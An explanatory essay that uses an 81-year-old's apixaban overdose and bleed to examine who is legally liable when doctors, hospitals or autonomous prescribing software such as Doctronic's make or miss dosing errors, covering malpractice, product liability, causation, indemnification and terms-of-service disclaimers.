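Suppose an 81-year-old man takes 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for atrial fibrillation, and his creatinine has risen to 1.7 mg/dL since his last prescription. The US label recommends half that dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL. He now meets the age and creatinine conditions, but a person or an automated system renews the 5 mg dose. A month later he is in hospital with a severe stomach bleed.

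To win a malpractice claim in the United States, a patient generally has to show that a professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and injured them as a result. If the professional was an employee, the patient can usually sue the employer too. The patient can also sue a hospital for its own carelessness, such as choosing bad software or allowing too little time for review.

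A product liability claim against the developer depends on whether the software was defective, perhaps because of its design or missing warnings. American courts have disagreed over whether software counts as a product. A new European Union directive treats it as one, for products that go on sale from December 9, 2026. The directive also lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

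Proving that the wrong dose caused the bleed may be the hardest part, because apixaban sometimes causes bleeding at the right dose. Let R₁ be his risk of a severe bleed on the dose he took and R₀ his risk on the correct one. The probability that the error caused his bleed is roughly

**(R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁**

Courts usually ask whether an error more likely than not caused the injury, so a dosing error has to more than double the patient's risk. If the error raised the yearly risk from 2 percent to 6, the probability that it caused the injury is 67 percent, and the patient could win. If it raised the risk from 4 percent to 6, the probability is 33 percent, and the patient could lose even if everyone agreed that the dose was wrong.

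### The doctor follows wrong advice

In the first version, the software recommends renewing 5 mg and a doctor approves it. The man can sue the doctor, the doctor's employer and the developer.

The doctor can't avoid liability simply by blaming the software, since the dosing rule is on the label and a careful doctor would know that an 81-year-old needs a recent kidney test. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in JAMA in 2019 that existing law gives doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors are fairly safe from liability if they follow the usual standard of care, but they take a risk if they depart from it because of an AI recommendation, even if the AI is usually right.

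If the software makes a mistake, its developer will say that a doctor was there to catch it. American courts have long let makers of prescription drugs and devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, a rule known as the learned intermediary doctrine. A developer could argue that the same rule covers its software. A doctor's approval can therefore help the company's legal defense even if the doctor catches no mistakes.

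Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, think it unreasonable to put the whole burden of liability on the doctor. They argue that an X-ray only captures the patient's condition, whereas decision-support software combines the patient's data with medical knowledge to produce a recommendation that someone could follow without further thought. Courts can divide damages among several defendants, but Giorgetti and colleagues worry that the doctor's share will exceed the doctor's part in the decision.

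### The doctor overrides right advice

Now suppose the software recommends 2.5 mg and cites the new creatinine result. The doctor thinks the result is a blip and keeps the dose at 5 mg, and the man bleeds.

When a doctor rejects correct AI advice and the patient is harmed, the developer has little liability because its product gave the right advice. The doctor's legal risk is high because the record shows both the correct warning and the decision to ignore it. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. Participants read short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides. Still, a doctor who knows of such results has a reason to accept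 AI advice that seems wrong.

On November 9, 2026, American Medical Association delegates adopted a policy to lobby for legislation that shields doctors from being sued for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy would place liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product harms a patient.

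If the protection is as broad as it appears from that summary, the man with the bleed might have nobody to sue, because the software wasn't defective and the doctor would be immune. Doctors also often reject good advice, as CORA's users did in 67 decisions. Under a narrower law, disagreeing with software would not in itself be evidence of negligence, but the man could still win by showing that a careful doctor would have lowered the dose, whatever the software recommended.

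### No doctor saw the case

In the third version, the software renews the 5 mg prescription by itself, as Doctronic's may eventually do in Utah. No doctor made a decision for a court to examine, so the man would mainly sue the company. He might also sue the pharmacy, or a doctor whose name is on the renewal. Utah's promise not to discipline such doctors doesn't stop a patient from suing them.

The company can no longer use its best defence from the first version, that a doctor should have caught the error. But the patient faces a new difficulty, because malpractice law compares a professional with a reasonable colleague, and there is no settled standard for a reasonable prescribing program. A court could ask whether a careful doctor would have renewed the dose on the same information, or whether the company took enough care in designing and testing its software. The first standard suits the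 patient better, since the label is clear and he wouldn't have to understand the program.

*AI liability*, a contributed article in Becker's Hospital Review, points out that neither a hospital nor a court can work out what caused an injury without knowing which version of the model ran and what it produced. It therefore proposes requiring time-stamped logs. It also cites a World Health Organization survey of Europe in which only four countries had liability standards for AI errors.

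### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the system and the company behind it.

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Vasquez was at fault, but a person at fault can still take more of the blame than her control over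 the system justifies.

Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys software that outperforms its doctors, makes the doctors "controllers" of the software's output, and gives them more patients because checking is quicker. If such a clinic allowed four hours for 400 prescription renewals, a doctor would have 36 seconds for each. Looking up a patient's age, weight, creatinine and new drugs might take two minutes, or more than 13 hours for the whole list. If a renewal then caused a bleed, the doctor's name would be on it, even though the manager who wrote the schedule had made most of the checks impossible.

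A patient's lawyer could use the schedule as evidence against the hospital. It would help if the law put some of the duty on hospitals from the start. California has moved that way with a new law that, KFF reports, requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which nobody deserves the blame for harm a machine causes. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. If it then injures someone, blaming either of them would be unjust, and blaming the machine would be pointless.

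The argument works better for single errors than for error rates. Nobody at the company could have predicted that this man would get the wrong dose. But if tests showed one wrong dose per thousand renewals, the company could predict about 100 in its first 100,000. Whoever chose to launch anyway can answer for that choice, just as the head of a hospital answers for understaffing a ward without knowing which patient will suffer. The argument for a gap is more convincing when careful testing would not have revealed that kind of failure. Even then, the law can make the company compensate the patient without blaming anyone, though he might not get the apology he wanted.

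*Beyond the Exam*, a contributed paper in Becker's Hospital Review, draws a stronger conclusion from the fact that software can't be accountable as a doctor can. It proposes "redlines", clinical decisions that must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. This contradicts the AMA's principle that evidence can earn clinical authority. The paper's premise is sound, since a program can't regret an error or lose a licence it cares about. But that premise supports requiring a person or organisation to answer for each decision, and a company that issues renewals could do that without a doctor approving each one. Adding a doctor's signature so that there is someone to blame would close the accountability gap by making the doctor a crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little control over.

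### Developers and indemnification clauses

Vaidya reports that provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers accountable. The groups are right that a tool's developer can best evaluate the model itself. But the developer can fairly answer that it doesn't control which patients a hospital uses the tool on, whether the tool receives up-to-date blood tests, or whether someone has switched off a warning.

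Contracts often matter more than this argument does. An indemnification clause requires one party to cover the other's losses. If the hospital has signed one in the developer's favour and the man wins $600,000 from the developer, the hospital may have to pay that amount. A court could then assign fault correctly and still leave the developer with no financial reason to fix the software. The AMA's liability framework, released in late October, targets these clauses and splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

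Dividing liability by who controlled the failure seems right for the apixaban case. The developer would pay if its program ignored a creatinine result it had received, and the hospital would pay if it never connected the laboratory system to the program. The doctor would pay if they saw the result, had time to act on it, and renewed the 5 mg dose anyway.

### Doctronic's terms of service

A doctor who renews a patient's apixaban can't deny that she is his doctor or limit her liability to $200. Doctronic's terms contained similar provisions. In its memorandum of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy quotes a claim from the terms that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same part of the terms denied that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care or from misreading its output, and capped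 damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient who renewed one drug every month at $4 a renewal would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200.

The office objected that Doctronic takes part in issuing prescriptions and so exercises the kind of clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and exempt claims about renewals from the cap. It is unclear whether Doctronic has made these changes. Courts in many states refuse to enforce waivers of medical negligence, but such waivers may still discourage patients from seeking legal advice.

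Accepting liability also means being able to pay. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI system. The insurance is a real commitment, though it seems inconsistent with terms that deny malpractice liability altogether.

Full liability could also help sort decisions by stakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that errors in 100,000 anticoagulant renewals cause ten serious bleeds, and that each bleed costs the company $500,000. The average cost is $50 per renewal, far more than the $4 fee. If errors in statin renewals cause one equally costly injury per million renewals, the average is 50 cents. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would keep renewing statins, but it would either stop renewing anticoagulants, charge more for them or pay a doctor to check them.

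In practice, few injured patients sue. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. If one injured patient in fifty files a claim, the anticoagulant cost falls from $50 to $1 per renewal, and Doctronic's fee covers it. Patients may be even less likely to sue over a renewal that no doctor saw, because they may never learn that the dose was wrong. Utah would therefore need to look for injuries itself, for example by checking hospital records for bleeds among patients whose anticoagulants the software renewed.
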